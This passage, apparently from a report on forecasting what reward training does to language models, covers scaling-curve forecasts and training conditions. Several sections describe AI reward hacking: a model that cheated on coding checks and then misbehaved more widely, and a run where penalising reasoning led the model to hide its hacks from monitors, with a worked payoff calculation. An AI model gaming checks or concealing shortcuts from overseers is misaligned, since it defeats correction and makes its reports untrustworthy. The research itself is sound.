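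Kalai and colleagues derive a separate prediction for pretraining, where nobody grades the answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of how often a question will concern a fact missing from the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the missing ones.

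This forecast depends on the training data as well as the objective. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The prediction loss encourages calibration. An uncalibrated model could avoid false statements by answering every question with "I don't know", but it would predict the training text very badly.

### Forecasting the score of a training run

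Researchers can also predict how far a reward-training run will raise a model's score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit this curve to the early part of a run:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the computation used so far, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), and R(C) is the share of answers that are correct. R0 is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. Cmid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

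Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, Cmid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The curve gives a score of 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 100,000. The last 80,000 GPU-hours add only about 6 points.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score closely followed the forecast. A forecast for a larger model, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, was also accurate. When they ran the same training three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about two percentage points in either direction.

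This kind of forecast requires a run that is already under way. Khatri and colleagues usually leave roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them makes it less stable. They fit the curve to results on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, so the forecast applies to new problems of the same kind.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested such forecasts on other subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning.

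They also compared the curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time the computation doubles. The simpler curve has no ceiling, so it cannot hold forever, but both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the mixed run levelled off. So a good early fit may not show whether a run is close to its ceiling.

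### Why the curve does not identify the strategy

A score averages over all of a model's answers, and different mixtures of strategies can produce the same average. One model might check every answer and get 60% right. Another might check half, getting 80% of those right and 40% of the rest. Both score 60%, so a curve fitted to the score cannot distinguish them.

Cheng and colleagues derive the curve from selection among strategies. Their theory, like Chen, Li and Zou's, separates choosing a strategy from writing an answer. Late in training, the success rate of strategies that are valid for a given problem stays constant, so the score rises only because the model chooses a valid one more often. Both curves approximate this rise well over a limited range of computation. The theory treats all valid strategies alike at this stage, so the curve has the same shape whether the valid strategy is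 checking, backtracking or something else.

Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after it was trained on mathematics. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before training and again afterward. A language model helped them sort the answers by method, so that an exhaustive search and an algebraic shortcut counted as different methods.

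However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. One programming question asked for places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 of the starting model's answers compared pairs of places directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. A forecast of the score could not have predicted this change in method.

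Sixteen answers are too few to show that binary search was new to the model. Taking more samples from the starting model might have revealed binary search as a candidate strategy, but looking at the score could not have.

### Behaviour that the reward did not predict

Different rules can earn the same reward during training but produce different behaviour afterwards. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that always goes right do equally well. Only a level with the coin somewhere else would show which rule the agent had learned.

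Training also misses rewards that a model never comes across. If a glitch in a strategy game gave a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions, an agent that picked each correct action half the time would complete it about once in 10^90 attempts.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its training rewarded the cheating because the automatic checks accepted it. The model then began to misbehave in other situations, in ways that had never earned it reward. Someone who knew only the rewards would have expected the cheating but would have had no reason to expect the other misbehaviour.

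In the same study, when the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. One explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate forbidden cheating with other bad conduct. If so, predicting the effects of training depends on knowing both whether an action earns reward and what it is associated with in the pretraining text.

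In a small Google training run that did not contribute to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the case, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about as common as before.

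If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 1. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0, which is less than honest work, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns 1, the highest reward of the three.

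Someone who knew that the penalty applied to the model's reasoning could have predicted that the model would mention its hacks less often. If they had known only that the developers were penalising hacks, they would probably have predicted fewer hacks instead. Even knowing exactly what was penalised, they would have found the size of the effect hard to forecast, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end of the run.

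### What a forecast needs besides the objective

Suppose a developer wants to know how common re-checking will be after 30 steps of reward training. In the earlier example of the natural-gradient rule, re-checks start in 1% of answers and raise an answer's chance of success from 40% to 60%. After 30 steps, they appear in about 80% of answers. Each row of the table changes one condition and keeps the others, including the objective, the same.

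| What changes | New condition | Answers with a re-check after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | As described | 80% |
| Starting model | Re-checks start in 0.01% of answers | 4% |
| Data | Easier questions, where re-checking adds only 2 points to the success rate | 2% |
| Algorithm | A length bias that favours re-checks as much as 5 extra points would | 95% |
| Range of tasks | Half the tasks have tight length limits, and re-checking costs 10 points on them | 4% |
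| Budget | Training stops after 15 steps | 17% |

The row for the range of tasks assumes that a re-checking habit carries over completely from one kind of task to another, so the model learns from the average effect of only 5 points. If the habit did not carry over at all, the model could learn to re-check on one kind of task and not on the other.

Experiments have shown large effects from each of these conditions. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with the same algorithm. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Only the Gemma model had already had instruction training, so the difference may come from earlier training and not only from the model family.

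Two OLMo 2 checkpoints with equal accuracy gained very different amounts from reward training, so a starting model's accuracy is not enough to predict its gain. Results for one model may also fail to carry over to another. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for misalignment, worked with OpenAI on a way to detect whether reward training makes a model favour whatever its grader likes. They took copies of a model saved at different points in training, taught them what the grader and another authority each liked, and measured whose preferences the copies favoured. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Apollo and OpenAI's reported effect using Olmo 3 and did not find it.

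A modest change in training data can reverse the predicted effect of training. Training Qwen on mathematics problems changed how many CodeContests programming problems it could solve when given many attempts, and Cheng and colleagues reversed that effect by adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data.

Details of the algorithm can matter just as much. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the software that wrote answers and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. But their final training method, which included several other improvements, worked about as well without this fix on the 8-billion-parameter model. A forecaster therefore cannot simply add up the effects of separate changes.

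The range of training tasks determines which strategies are reinforced across many problems. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, training on one problem changes a model's choice of strategy on similar problems. The model comes to favour the strategies that work on the most similar training problems, even on a new problem where they fail. For example, a model trained only on problems that algebra can solve might try algebra on a planning puzzle that requires trial and error. Its accuracy on the puzzle would fall even though training had never penalised trial and error there. Variety can also help a rare habit spread. In the toy model of reward-seeking, the habit needed a minimum number of environments to spread.

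Short training trials can favor methods that do worse in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues found that training with small batches of questions sometimes gave better results early on, but larger batches overtook them and leveled off at a higher score. Raising the maximum answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.

The numbers in the re-checking example are invented, but developers can measure the real ones with the sampling and removal tests described earlier. The results change during training, so a forecast needs regular updates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training set-ups.
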